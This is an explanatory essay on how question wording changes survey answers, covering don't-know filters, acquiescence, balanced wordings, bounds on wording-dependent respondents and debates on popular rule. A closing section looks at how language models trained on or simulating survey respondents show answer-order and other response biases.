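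effect = b₀ + b₁ × (value of freedom) + b₂ × (support without "freedom") + b₃ × (religiosity)

The estimate of b₁ was 41.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 15.3 to 68.5. At that estimate, a country that scored 0.1 higher than another on the value of freedom (half the distance between neighbouring answers) would have a wording effect about 4 points larger.

The estimate is based on eight countries, very few for a model with four coefficients. Because the survey does not cover the United States, Canada or Taiwan, only two of the eight, Germany and the Netherlands, had a significant wording effect. The regression therefore largely compares those two with the other six. The survey item is also about personal independence, which a person can value while wanting to silence people who attack religion.

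To include all 11 countries, Silber and colleagues grouped them by whether their national anthems contain "free" or "freedom". Adding "freedom" to the question raised support by 3.8 points in the six countries whose anthems do and by 0.2 points in the other five. The five largest effects were all in the first group. If anthems were unrelated to the effect, this would happen about 1.3% of the time, or in 6 of the 462 possible ways to pick six countries out of 11.

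That result is striking for such a crude measure, but deciding which countries qualify takes some judgment. The Dutch anthem qualifies because a prince of Orange calls himself "ever free". Silber and colleagues acknowledge that France does not qualify, even though its national motto begins with liberty. Moving France to the other group would weaken the pattern, since France had the lowest result.

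Sweden appears to be an exception, because its anthem contains the word "freedom" but adding the word to the question had no significant effect. Sweden also had the highest support to begin with, at 94.2%. Its odds ratio of 1.28 is not far below the American one, and the confidence interval, about 0.8 to 1.9, is compatible with both no effect and an effect as large as Germany's. High initial support cannot explain the result in France, where a fifth of respondents would have stopped the speech and adding "freedom" did not increase support.

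Several of the other null results are also imprecise. The French sample had only 827 people, so the effect there could be anything from a 6-point drop to a 5-point rise, and the Norwegian interval also reaches 5 points. Iceland has the most convincing null result, with an interval of about 2 points either way. It is safer to say that the effect is absent or very small in a few countries than that it is absent in six.

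Translation could also have played a part. Only the German and Swedish versions added a literal "the freedom", while the Dutch, Danish and Norwegian ones referred to freedom of expression. But that phrase raised support in the Netherlands and hardly at all in Denmark, so it does not explain the pattern. Americans and Britons heard the same English words, and the effect was 3.0 points larger among Americans. That difference is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it is unclear whether the effect differs between the two countries even when the wording is the same.

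In the countries where the effect appeared, it was about 2.7 points smaller among highly educated people. Silber and colleagues suggest that these respondents think of free speech without a reminder. That fits their account, but highly educated people may also have been closer to the ceiling, which would leave less room for an effect. The explanation from values is plausible and has some support, but it needs testing in more countries, especially outside the West, where Taiwan was the only case. Silber and colleagues add that "freedom" may mean different things in different countries, such as a citizen's rights in the United States and independence from a neighbouring state in Taiwan.

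### Offering "don't know"

Interviewers usually accept "don't know" only if a respondent volunteers it. A don't-know filter presents it as a legitimate answer. The General Social Survey tested one in 1974 and 1982, with a question on whether local courts treat criminals too harshly or not harshly enough. For half the sample, the question ended, "or don't you think you have enough information about the courts to say?" The table gives Schuman and Scott's results, with the last row calculated from their figures.

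| | Standard, 1974 | Filter, 1974 | Standard, 1982 | Filter, 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not harshly enough | 77.9% | 60.3% | 86.2% | 76.3% |
| Too harshly or about right | 15.3% | 10.7% | 10.1% | 9.3% |
| Don't know | 6.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% | 14.4% |
| Not harshly enough, don't-knows left out | 83.6% | 84.9% | 89.5% | 89.1% |

The filter raised the share of "don't know" answers by 22 percentage points in 1974 and 11 points in 1982. It did not change the balance of opinion among people who still gave an opinion. Those who answered "don't know" because of the filter would otherwise have divided in roughly the same way as everyone else.

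Schuman and Scott report that the filter's effect did not change significantly over time. The odds ratio fell from 5.6 to 4.3, which could easily be chance, but in percentage points the effect halved, a drop of almost five standard errors. Both descriptions are correct. By 1982 fewer people in each half of the sample were unsure about the courts, so there were fewer whom the filter could prompt to say they didn't know.

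Comparing differently worded questions across years could greatly overstate a change in opinion. Demand for harsher courts appears to rise by 26 points if the 1974 figure comes from the filtered question and the 1982 figure from the standard one. Using the same question in both years gives a rise of 8 points on the standard version and 16 on the filtered one. Excluding "don't know" answers reduces both rises to between 4 and 6 points.

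According to Kalton and Schuman, a strong filter typically raises the share of "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 points, with smaller increases on familiar topics and larger ones on obscure topics. They also describe two experiments on proposed laws that hardly any respondent could have heard of. About 30% gave an opinion anyway, but no more than 10% did when the question offered "no opinion". Other researchers got similar results with an issue they had made up.

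On such topics a filter removes answers that people made up on the spot, but it is less clear that it did so in the question about the courts. Most people have some impression of how courts treat criminals, and the filter required them to have enough information, which is a stricter test than having a view. A cautious person could say they lacked information and still hold an opinion that would affect their vote.

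Offering a middle position has a similar effect on the marginals. In experiments that Kalton and Schuman review, it raised the share of neutral answers by 10 to 49 percentage points. In one series, the added neutral answers came proportionately from both sides, as with the filter on the courts question. In another series, this happened in only one of three experiments, so researchers cannot assume that a middle position will leave the balance between the sides unchanged.

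### Agreeing with the statement, whatever it is

The General Social Survey also compared two ways of asking about women in politics. Half the sample agreed or disagreed that "most men are better suited emotionally for politics than are most women". The other half was asked whether men were better suited, women were, or both were equally suited. The table gives the percentage who said men were better suited, by years of schooling.

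| Years of schooling | Agree–disagree, 1974 | Choice, 1974 | Agree–disagree, 1982 | Choice, 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 56.6% | 33.3% | 54.5% | 32.7% |
| 12 | 44.5% | 37.5% | 36.7% | 22.2% |
| 13 or more | 38.7% | 28.1% | 24.3% | 19.9% |
| Everyone | 47.0% | 33.1% | 37.7% | 24.4% |

In 1974, the statement drew 14 points more support than the choice version for the view that men were better suited, and in 1982 it drew 13 points more. The usual explanation is acquiescence. But the choice version also mentioned "equally suited", and some people may have picked that answer because they heard it. The differences therefore combine the effects of changing the format and adding an option.

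Reversing the statement isolates acquiescence better. In a Schuman and Presser experiment described by Kalton and Schuman, half the respondents heard the statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and the other half heard that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. In the first group, 59.6% agreed, but only 43.2% of the second group disagreed. If everyone gave an opinion, the other 56.8% of the second group agreed that social conditions were more to blame, so at least 16% of the public would have agreed with both statements.

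Recent work applies the same design to false rumours. In December 2020, researchers asked a random half of their American respondents about claims such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" and the other half about the same claims negated with "did not". *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (Hill and Roberts, 2025), a correction to their original article, restates the main finding that acquiescence can inflate estimates of such beliefs in the United States and China by up to 50%, so a true rate of 20% could be measured as 30%.

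The correction concerned education. The survey company had entered −3105 for 14 of about 2,000 people because their education was unknown, and the analysis treated that number as a real value. Without those 14 people, the result reversed, and better educated respondents appeared more prone to acquiescence, contrary to decades of research.

In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) traced that surprising result to the respondents. In August 2025 they repeated the experiment with 2,193 people on the original online platform and 3,036 people on a better panel, which could check respondents' stated education. They counted "not sure" as half an agreement.

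| | Original platform, 2020 | Same platform, 2025 | Better panel, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average acquiescence (points) | 14.7 | 11.7 | 4.9 |
| Change per step of education (points) | +2.2 | +1.2 | −0.3 |

On the original platform, acquiescence was again larger among people who reported more education, but on the better panel this relation disappeared. Cruz and colleagues conclude that inattentive or dishonest respondents had produced the relation on the original platform. Someone who clicks "agree" without reading may also claim a postgraduate degree they do not have. Excluding everyone who failed any attention check weakened the relation on that platform but did not eliminate it.

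Acquiescence averaged 4.9 points on the better panel, about ten standard errors from zero, so bad samples do not fully explain it. But the switch to that panel cut the estimate by more than half, and older online estimates may also be too high because of poor samples. The null result for education is also less certain than it looks. Within the margin of error, acquiescence could be about 6 points higher among the least educated than among the most educated, across the eight steps of the education scale. That gap would be larger than the average effect.

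Cruz and colleagues recommend stating both versions of a claim and asking which is more likely to be true. If researchers must use agree–disagree statements, which are also common in public votes on principles for AI, they should give a random half of respondents the opposite statement. However, *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* dealt with factual claims, and people may be more willing to agree with a stranger about a news story they only half remember than about their own values.

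Replacing agree–disagree statements with direct questions does not always improve the data. *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) compared the two formats for questions about people's influence on politics in the 2012 American National Election Study. The direct questions, which had answer options written to fit them, were no more reliable and no more closely related to other measures, even among the people most likely to acquiesce. The two formats may still give different percentages.

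### Mentioning one side or both

Schuman and Presser asked Americans whether, in a serious fuel shortage, there should be a law requiring people to turn down the heat in their homes. When the question didn't mention opposing the law, 38.3% were in favour. When it added "or do you oppose such a law?", support was 29.4%. The added words made opposition an equally acceptable reply, even though everybody already knew they could oppose the law.

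The 9-point gap is larger than usual. Kalton and Schuman report that merely mentioning the other side, as in "favour or oppose", generally makes only a small difference. But a later meta-analysis found that balancing a question significantly reduces support for the side it would otherwise favour, so omitting the other side has no obvious advantage.

Pollsters then have to decide how much space to give the other side. Payne thought in 1951 that "or not" might be too little and advised them to state the negative in detail. Shaeffer, Krosnick and colleagues tested his advice in two national telephone polls in 2002 (*Comparing the Quality of Data Obtained by Minimally Balanced and Fully Balanced*, 2005). Half of each sample was asked whether the government "is or is not doing enough" to protect citizens' rights in the war on terrorism, and the other half heard both positions stated in full.

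| | Short version: "doing enough" | Full version: "doing enough" |
|---|---|---|
| June 2002 (966 answers) | 67.4% | 66.5% |
| December 2002 (1,166 answers) | 64.2% | 63.6% |

Together, the two polls make a true difference of more than about 5 points unlikely. In the December poll, the question came near the end of an interview with about 65 opinion questions. Tired respondents might have chosen whichever side they heard first, but evidently they did not.

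Shaeffer and colleagues also tested whether the full version measured opinion better. If it did, answers to it should be more closely related to answers on similar topics. Only one of nine comparisons showed a significant difference, in favour of the full version. With nine independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 37%, so this result is little reason to prefer the full version.

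Both polls asked about the same topic, and they show that pollsters can balance a question like this one in fewer words. Because neither poll included a one-sided version, they don't show how much a one-sided question would have distorted the answers.

Kalton and Schuman distinguish a reminder that people may oppose X from a counterargument, which sets X against a definite alternative and often shifts answers a great deal. Suppose the heating question had ended, "or should people decide for themselves how warm to keep their homes?" Respondents would weigh personal liberty against saving fuel, and some might not have thought of liberty before. Like the word "freedom", a counterargument introduces a consideration. The gap between answers to the two versions depends on how many people care about that consideration and had not already taken it into account.

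### When the wording changes but the relations do not

Experienced analysts have long distrusted marginals for these reasons and preferred comparisons between groups. Suppose 60% of young people and 50% of old people support a policy, and a more favourable wording adds 10 points to each. Overall support depends on the wording, but the gap between young and old is 10 points either way. Schuman and Presser called this a form-resistant correlation, a relation between an answer and another variable that stays the same when the wording changes.

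Different wordings of a question often show similar changes over time. Between 1974 and 1982, the share of Americans who thought men were better suited to politics fell by 9.3 points on the agree–disagree version and 8.7 points on the other. Either version would have shown the trend, provided that surveys used the same one in both years.

Silber and colleagues found the same for countries. Across the 11 countries, the percentage who would permit the speech against religion when the question included the word "freedom" correlates at .90 with the percentage when it didn't. Silber and colleagues take this as strong support for form-resistant correlation. But adding the word changed support by at most 6 points, while support without it varied by 15 points between countries, so a high correlation was likely in any case.

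Individual comparisons did change. Without "freedom", the British were 3 points more tolerant than the Dutch, and with it they were 1 point less tolerant. Germany's lead over France grew from 1 point without the word to 7 points with it. Silber and colleagues' main finding, that the word affects answers in some countries and not others, departs from form-resistant correlation, because a wording effect cancels out of a comparison only if it is the same size in both groups.

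The relation between education and opinion often depends on the form of the question. In 1974 the least educated Americans were 18 points more likely than the most educated to agree that men were better suited to politics, but only 5 points more likely to say so when the question offered alternatives to that view. A researcher using only the first form would have concluded that education mattered, although the second showed no statistically significant relation. The difference between the two forms was of only borderline significance in 1974, but it was significant in 1982.

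Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, sorted common wording changes by whether they affect how answers correlate with variables such as education. Using agree–disagree statements, asking open instead of closed questions, and changing the tone of a word could each alter the correlation with education. Balancing a question, adding a middle position and adding a don't-know filter mainly changed the overall percentages giving each answer. They warned that combining several questions into an index does not adequately solve the problem of altered correlations.

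The distinction has held up fairly well. In the 1974 courts experiment, the filter seemed to change how closely "don't know" answers were related to education, but Schuman and Scott did not find this in 1982 and attributed the earlier result to sampling error. One such chance result is unsurprising, since Schuman and Presser list more than 200 experiments in *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980*, and about ten in 200 tests would reach the 5% level by chance.

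Kalton and Schuman report that filters had little effect on how opinions related to background variables, but sometimes changed the relation between two opinions, strengthening it in one case and weakening it in another. Open questions could change these relations more. Men were more likely than women to pick pay and advancement from a list of things they wanted in a job, but this difference did not appear when people answered in their own words.

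Acquiescence is especially troublesome when researchers relate two sets of agree–disagree statements to each other. Let T and S be a person's real positions on two subjects, and A the person's tendency to agree. The measured answers are X = T + A and Y = S + A. If A is unrelated to both positions, then

cov(X, Y) = cov(T, S) + var(A).

The last term is always positive. If the true covariance were −0.10 and the variance of A were 0.15, the researcher would measure +0.05 and wrongly conclude that people who hold one view tend to hold the other. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) found, in 160 tests on subjects such as populism, conspiracy beliefs, racism and sexism, that acquiescence could severely distort relations and even reverse their sign. The two usual remedies, mixing in reversed statements and modelling the tendency to agree, did not always give the same estimates.

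Acquiescence can also distort comparisons between countries. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of family values and gender roles in Europe, cites evidence that people in Spain, Italy and Greece acquiesce more than people in Germany, France and England. A researcher who asked people in all six countries to agree or disagree with a traditional statement about the family could mistake some of this acquiescence for traditional values. The high correlation for the speech against religion does not rule out this error, because it came from adding a word to a yes-or-no question about one speech.

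## What can be inferred when answers depend on the wording

Comparing groups or years can sometimes avoid the problem of wording effects, but a government that wants to know whether most people support a policy needs the level of support, and two wordings give two levels. Their implications for public opinion depend on how many people would have taken the other side if they had heard the other question. A split ballot cannot count those people because it asks each respondent only one version, but the two percentages limit how many there could be.

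### How many people would change sides

Among people with an opinion in Rugg's experiment, 25% would allow speeches against democracy and 46% would not forbid them. Suppose for now that each person had a definite answer to both questions, though each was asked only one. Let y be the percentage who would say yes to both, meaning they would allow the speeches and also forbid them. If the two halves of the sample were alike, the totals in this table hold for everyone, and subtraction gives the sizes of the other three groups.

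| | No, don't forbid | Yes, forbid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, allow | 25 − y | y | 25 |
| No, don't allow | 21 + y | 54 − y | 75 |
| Total | 46 | 54 | 100 |

People who would allow the speeches and not forbid them are permissive under both wordings. People who would forbid them and not allow them are prohibitive under both. Everyone else is a wording-dependent respondent, meaning a person who would take a different side if asked the other version. Their share is

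y + (21 + y) = 21 + 2y.

No group can be smaller than zero, so y can be at most 25. The share of wording-dependent respondents therefore lies between 21% and 71%.

| Would say yes to both | Permissive under both | Prohibitive under both | Wording-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 54% | 21% |
| 5% | 20% | 49% | 31% |
| 25% | 0% | 29% | 71% |

If nobody would say yes both to allowing the speeches and to forbidding them, the share of people whose answer depends on the wording is exactly 21%. At the other extreme, everyone who said yes to allowing them would also say yes to forbidding them. That is hard to believe, because it would mean that nobody was consistently tolerant of such speeches. But some people may well say yes to both, since acquiescence leads some people to agree with opposite statements.

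The limits also change if people without an opinion are included. Then 21% would permit the speeches when asked whether to "allow" them and 39% when asked whether to "forbid" them, so at least 18% of the public would have answered differently under the other wording. No more than 46% could favor prohibition under both wordings, which is less than a majority.

Even loose limits can show a change over time. When Krosnick and Schuman put Rugg's questions to Americans in 1983, opposition to the speeches ranged from 14% to 43%, depending on the verb and on how sure respondents were. The lowest figure for 1940, counting all respondents, was 46%. Opposition was lower in 1983 whichever verb is used for each year, so the choice of verb cannot explain the drop.

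### The preferences of people who answer consistently

Economists face a similar problem when people's choices depend on which option is the default. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-preference analysis with framing effects*, developed a method to address it. Under four assumptions, the method recovers the preferences of the people whose choices stay the same whichever option is the default, even though nobody can tell who those people are. They use the word "frame" for any feature that affects choices but not preferences, such as a default or a verb.

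| Assumption | What it means for Rugg's questions |
|---|---|
| Frame separability | A person prefers the same policy whichever verb the question contains |
| Frame exogeneity | The verb a person hears is unrelated to how that person would answer either question |
| Consistency principle | People who take the same side under both verbs really prefer that side |
| Frame monotonicity | If the verb changes people's answers, it moves all of them in the same direction |

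Random assignment takes care of exogeneity. Monotonicity means that y is zero, and it does most of the work. The word "allow" makes people less willing to permit the speeches, so anyone who says yes to it would also have said no to "forbid". By the same reasoning, anyone who says yes to "forbid" would have said no to "allow". These people make up 25% and 54% of those with an opinion, or 79% together. The permissive share of consistent respondents is therefore

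0.25 / (0.25 + 0.54) = 0.25 / 0.79 ≈ 0.32.

With 500 people in each half of the sample, the standard error of this 32% would be about 2 points. If some people would say yes to both questions, the true share is lower; for example, it would be 29% if y were 5.

Averaging the two wordings gives 35.5% instead of 32%. The average counts each wording-dependent respondent as half permissive and half prohibitive, which biases the result towards 50%. Goldin and Reck point out that a referendum with randomly assigned wordings would have the same bias, which could change the outcome if the measure needed a supermajority.

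The 32% excludes the 21% whose answers depend on the verb. They might all prefer to permit the speeches, or all prefer to ban them, so the permissive share of everyone with an opinion could be anywhere from 25% to 46%. Most people would oppose the speeches in either case, although the 54% who oppose them under both wordings would be less than two standard errors above half in a sample of that size.

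Without monotonicity, finding a majority on the same side under both wordings does not strictly prove that most people hold that view. In the extreme case where y is 25 and every wording-dependent respondent prefers to permit the speeches, 71% of people would favour permission, although a majority opposed it on both questions.

It is risky to assume that wording-dependent people have the same preferences as everyone else, which would make the overall figure 32% too. Goldin and Reck's main example illustrates the risk. In April 1998 a large American health care and insurance company began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Participation was 49.1% while employees had to sign up and 85.9% once they had to opt out. By the same formula, 77.7% of the consistent employees preferred to take part.

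For the other employees, the estimate depends on the assumptions. If their preferences matched those of consistent colleagues of the same pay, age, sex and race, 70.9% of them preferred to take part. In a model where people stick with the default when little is at stake for them, the estimate is only 56.1%. Groups with a larger share of consistent employees tended to favor the plan more, which is evidence against treating the two kinds of employee as alike.

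A pollster could learn more by varying how susceptible people are to the wording, for instance by hurrying some of them. Goldin and Reck illustrate this with invented figures about sharing personal data. In one condition, 75% of customers choose consistently, including 40% who favour sharing. In a second, 95% choose consistently, including 45% who favour sharing. The additional 20% who choose consistently include only 5% of all customers who favour sharing, or one in four of those added. Rugg's experiment did not vary susceptibility, so his figures cannot support such an estimate.

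The method also cannot correct a bias that affects both versions equally. Someone who answers to please an interviewer or to show support for a party may take the same side under both verbs without believing in it, and that answer would count as a preference under the consistency principle.

### When even the majority is undetermined

The same reasoning leads to a much weaker conclusion when applied to the General Social Survey. In 1985, 19% of Americans with an opinion said the country spent too little on "welfare", and 65% said the same about "assistance to the poor". If both questions are about the same policy, and the word "welfare" never makes anyone more supportive of spending, the share who want more spending lies between 19% and 65%. That range includes 50%, so the experiment cannot show whether a majority wants more spending.

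About 55% of people would answer consistently under either wording, and 35% of them would want more spending. The answers of the remaining 45% would depend on the wording, and this share is more than twice the minimum for Rugg's questions. A majority of the public would want more spending only if at least two thirds of that 45% really did. The split ballot does not show whether they do.

These limits apply only if respondents have the same policy in mind under both wordings, which is doubtful for "welfare". Goldin and Reck give the example of a person who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. The season changes what the person wants, so it is not a frame, and the two choices do not reflect a single preference. Similarly, if the two names make respondents think of different programmes, the 19% and the 65% measure opinions about different things.

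### What an attitude is

The calculations so far assume that people have preferences before the interview starts. Opinion research has traditionally assumed this too, treating a survey answer as a report of a stored opinion. Repeated interviews give reason to doubt this view. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) points out that only about half of respondents typically give the same answer when asked the same question again, and that about 30% could do so by chance. Studies with three or more interviews suggest that most of these changes are random rather than lasting changes of mind.

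In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse attributed the instability of survey answers mainly to people who had no meaningful opinion but politely picked an answer almost at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that people do have stable "true attitudes" and that vague questions make their answers fluctuate around those attitudes.

If Converse is right about an issue, pollsters should try to exclude people who have no opinion, whereas if Achen is right, better questions should bring answers closer to a fixed value. But Krosnick and Schuman found a large forbid–allow asymmetry among people who were very certain, who are hard to dismiss as having no opinion. Zaller and Feldman object to Achen's view because "measurement error" often makes up half or more of the variation in answers, and calling it error does not explain where it comes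 from.

Their own model has three parts. Most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues. When they hear a question, they average the considerations on their minds at that moment. Chance partly determines which ones those are, but recent thoughts are more likely to come up, including any the questionnaire has just prompted.

Suppose 80% of a person's considerations favour the liberal side. If she answers with the first one that occurs to her, she will give the liberal answer 80% of the time, and two interviews will produce the same answer 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If she thinks of three and goes with the majority, she will give the liberal answer about 90% of the time, and two interviews will match about 81% of the time. This would explain why people who know more about politics tend to give more stable answers.

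A change of wording can alter the odds. Take someone with four considerations in favour of permitting a speech and six against, who answers with the first that comes to mind. If all ten are equally likely to come up, the chance of a permissive answer is 40%. Now suppose that "forbid" reminds people of civil liberties, as Rugg suggested, and makes each of the four permissive considerations twice as likely to come up as each of the others. The chance becomes

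(4 × 2) / (4 × 2 + 6) = 8/14 ≈ 57%.

Suppose every member of the public had a 40% chance of giving the tolerant answer to one question and a 57% chance of giving it to the other. Goldin and Reck's formula would still divide these identical people into 40% who are permissive, 43% who are prohibitive and 17% who depend on the wording. If each person's two answers were drawn separately, about half of the public would take different sides on the two questions. Many of them would be tolerant on the first but not the second, which monotonicity rules out. The limits on how many people would change sides would still hold, but the groups would no longer consist of people with lasting preferences.

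Zaller and Feldman tested their model in the 1987 election pilot study, which interviewed 457 people in May and 360 in June. Half of the respondents answered a policy question and then immediately explained what had gone through their minds. The other half talked about the issue before answering. Roughly 75% of those who talked first expressed some ambivalence, compared with 36% to 48% of those who answered first.

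People with mixed considerations also changed their answers more often. In the half that explained their answers afterwards, some people's remarks on aid to Black Americans all pointed the same way, and 96% of them took the same side in both interviews. Among those whose remarks were evenly balanced, 57% did, but there were only seven of them. The pattern was similar for job guarantees and government services.

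That evidence supports the model but does not prove that the considerations caused the answers. Remarks made after an answer correlated with it at about 0.70, while remarks made beforehand correlated with it at only about 0.40. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of the difference to coding errors. Another possible explanation is that people who have just taken a side mention the reasons that justify it.

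The model helps explain why being certain of an answer does so little to reduce wording effects. One respondent, a teacher, emphatically wanted more government services in May because schools were in crisis. A month later, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher showed no sign of conflict in either interview. Someone like this could be very certain each time and still answer differently when a change in wording brings a different consideration to mind.

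Some opinions are probably more fixed than this. Psychologists have found that people keep a running evaluation of other people and update it as they learn more, so they can report it without searching for reasons. Zaller and Feldman accepted this for politicians but knew of no evidence that people also keep running evaluations of policies. Zaller later acknowledged that the fuller version of the model in his 1992 book overlooks some attitudes that political leaders find harder to shape.

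### Bartels's argument against popular rule

If answers depend on which considerations a question brings up, better polling cannot fix the problem this creates for majority rule. Bartels (2003), in *Is “Popular Rule” Possible?*, argues that citizens have "attitudes but not preferences". He accepts that people have real values and beliefs, but argues that these are too incomplete and inconsistent to produce one ranking of policies, so a government often has no public preference to follow.

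Bartels argues from the premise that there is no neutral way to ask a question. He uses the experiment on Communist reporters, in which support for admitting them doubled after a question about American reporters in Russia. Many people would consider the higher figure more legitimate, because respondents had taken fairness into account. But a different question might have reminded them of espionage or press freedom. No pollster can bring up every relevant consideration, and Bartels sees no agreed standard for choosing which to include.

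He thinks the problem affects familiar issues too. In a 1997 survey, Americans rated "pro-life people" and "pro-choice people" much more favourably than "opponents of abortion" and "supporters of abortion". Abortion had been publicly debated for decades, yet the difference appeared among both well-informed and poorly informed respondents.

Question wording may also matter outside surveys. In 1997 Houston's city council changed the wording of a referendum on affirmative action. The original version would have banned discrimination and "preferential treatment", and polls suggested it would pass. The council instead asked voters whether to ban affirmative action in city contracting and hiring, which had the same legal effect. Voters rejected the ban by 55% to 45%. Nobody voted on the original wording, so the case is less conclusive than an experiment, but it shows that politicians thought the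 wording was important enough to fight over.

Bartels concludes that democratic theory needs moral grounds for preferring one frame to another. Theorists cannot choose the frame that best reflects public preferences, because answers that vary with the frame leave those preferences undetermined. Without such grounds, he suggests, the public may have little more than an occasional veto over what political leaders do.

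### Replies to Bartels

Bartels's most dramatic example, the contrast between "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", is one of his weakest. He treats the two phrases as names for the same set of programmes and dismisses attempts to distinguish them, but Huber and Paris argued that respondents do.

His "forbid" and "allow" questions are more clearly equivalent, but they don't always leave it unclear what the majority thinks. He cites three American experiments from the mid-1970s in which 44% to 48% of people would "not allow" a speech and only about half as many would "forbid" it. Neither wording produced a majority against the speech, so a government that needed to know only whether most people wanted a ban would have received the same answer from both.

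Frames do not always change opinions. *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response* (Zaller 1990) reports that they altered support in two of the four issue areas tested in a 1989 pilot survey. Bartels could reply that a government cannot know in advance which issues framing will affect. This uncertainty is a reason to test several wordings of an important question, but it does not justify the general claim that the public has no preferences.

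Zaller and Feldman are less pessimistic than Bartels, although they agree that people seldom have fixed opinions. They read a poll as a balance of considerations. If 55% approve of a president, the public is on balance favourable, even if a somewhat different 55% would say so next week. Random changes in individual answers largely cancel out in a big sample, but the effect of a wording change does not, because it pushes many people in the same direction. Their reply therefore shows that a result can be meaningful for a given question, but not which question a government should use.

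Public debate may help settle that, since people outside a survey rarely hear only one side. As Druckman (2001) notes, opinions about a Ku Klux Klan rally can depend on whether people see it as an issue of free speech or public safety. Later experiments found that competition between political elites, deliberation and expertise all affect how much framing changes opinions. A poll that mentions only one consideration may therefore exaggerate how easily opinion would move in a campaign where people hear both sides.

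Competition between the two sides only partly solves the problem. One side may have more money or a more memorable slogan, and the ballot paper has to use one wording even after a balanced campaign. People still reacted to the abortion labels after both sides had spent years promoting their own terms.

Deliberative polls, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, could go further. A random sample of citizens studies an issue with experts and moderators before giving an opinion, to find out what the public would think if it had a better chance to consider the question. Bartels doubts that a few days of discussion would reconcile people's views of "welfare" and "assistance to the poor". He also points to New England town meetings, where informal networks often settle important decisions in advance and people with higher status have more influence.

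Zaller and Feldman expected people in their experiment to give more reliable answers if they talked about an issue first, because they would have more considerations in mind. Among politically aware respondents, talking first roughly doubled the strength of the connection between general ideology and opinions on specific policies, but it did not make their answers more stable from one interview to the next. Less aware respondents' answers became less stable.

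The negative result is uncertain because people in the comparison group could say they had no interest in the issue. Many of those with weak opinions therefore dropped out, which made the remaining group look more consistent. Still, the psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues also found that explaining one's reasons can make stated attitudes predict behaviour less reliably, especially among people who know little about the subject. They suggested that people overemphasise reasons that are easy to put into words and neglect their feelings.

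Thinking aloud for a minute on the telephone is very different from spending a weekend in discussion with experts and people who disagree. To test whether deliberation reduces wording effects, researchers would need to assign the wording at random both before and after the discussion. If the gap between answers about "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" shrank, the discussion might have settled participants' preferences or taught them that the two names cover the same programmes. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would also have to ask participants which programmes they had in mind.

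## Language models that answer or predict survey questions

Researchers now also use survey percentages to build and test language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting which words come next. In some projects, they train a model to match the share of people who choose each answer, or test whether it does. In others, they use a model in place of respondents by describing a person to it, such as a conservative woman from the South, and asking it to answer as that person would.

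Either way, the human figure used for comparison usually comes from one wording. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) gives an example from OpinionQA, a collection of about 500 questions from Pew Research Center polls. When people were asked what priority they would give to more federal spending on education, 53.8% chose "a top priority". The paper labels the response percentages in this example "ground truth". They are accurate for that question, but the percentages for a question about welfare would be very different if the pollster had written "assistance to the poor" instead of "welfare".

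Studies with simulated respondents have the same limitation. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) used identical question texts for simulated people from 28 countries, although the real respondents had heard the questions in their own languages. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) scored simulated people on General Social Survey questions but reported a single accuracy of 0.67 for "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", which can't show whether the simulated people answered differently depending on which name was used.

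### The first systematic test

In 2023 Tjuatja and colleagues ran what *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the first explicit test of acquiescence and four other human response biases in language models. They wrote questions in pairs and compared each model's answers to the two versions. Depending on the pair, the second version replaced "allow" with "forbid", reversed the order of the answers, invited agreement, or added a "don't know" option or a middle position. The nine models included several versions of Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

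For each kind of change, the researchers worked out which way people's answers usually move and scored the model's shift in that direction. For the two verbs, the score was

shift = share answering "not allow" − share answering "forbid".

Tjuatja and colleagues counted a positive average as human-like. As a control, they also added typos to the questions, since typos don't change people's opinions.

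The models mostly failed both parts of the test. According to the summary in *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), they did not show human-like response biases, and their answers shifted in response to changes that do not affect people's answers. If a typing error shifts a model's answers as much as "forbid" does, even a shift in the same direction as people's is weak evidence that the verb affected the model as it affects people.

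The forbid–allow asymmetry differs greatly between topics and is sometimes reversed, so a model that shows no gap on a particular question may be answering as people would. To check, researchers would need people's answers to both versions of that question. The models tested have also long been superseded, so the results may not hold for current ones.

### A gap that comes from the order of the answers

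A model can produce a forbid–allow gap without reacting to the verbs at all. Suppose a model would express opposition to a speech p percent of the time, but the answers appear as "A. Yes" and "B. No", and the model picks B k points too often. It then chooses "no, do not allow" p + k percent of the time and "yes, forbid" only p − k percent of the time, so

gap = (p + k) − (p − k) = 2k.

A bias of 8 points towards the second answer produces a gap of 16 points, the same as Rugg's when all respondents are counted. Listing "no" first would reverse the gap.

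*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for a small model, Phi-3-mini, and the average answer moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to 20 percentage points on a yes-no question. The researchers then used each scale order for half of the answers, which cancels the bias in the average but not in individual answers.

Ordering biases also appear in models other than Phi-3-mini, which is much smaller than the leading models. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) cites a test of 43 models that found these biases on questions from the American Community Survey. *Probable but Not Valid* reports that correcting for the order and labels of the answer options moves models' answers towards equal shares for every option. Some apparent opinions may therefore have been little more than a tendency to choose a certain letter or position.

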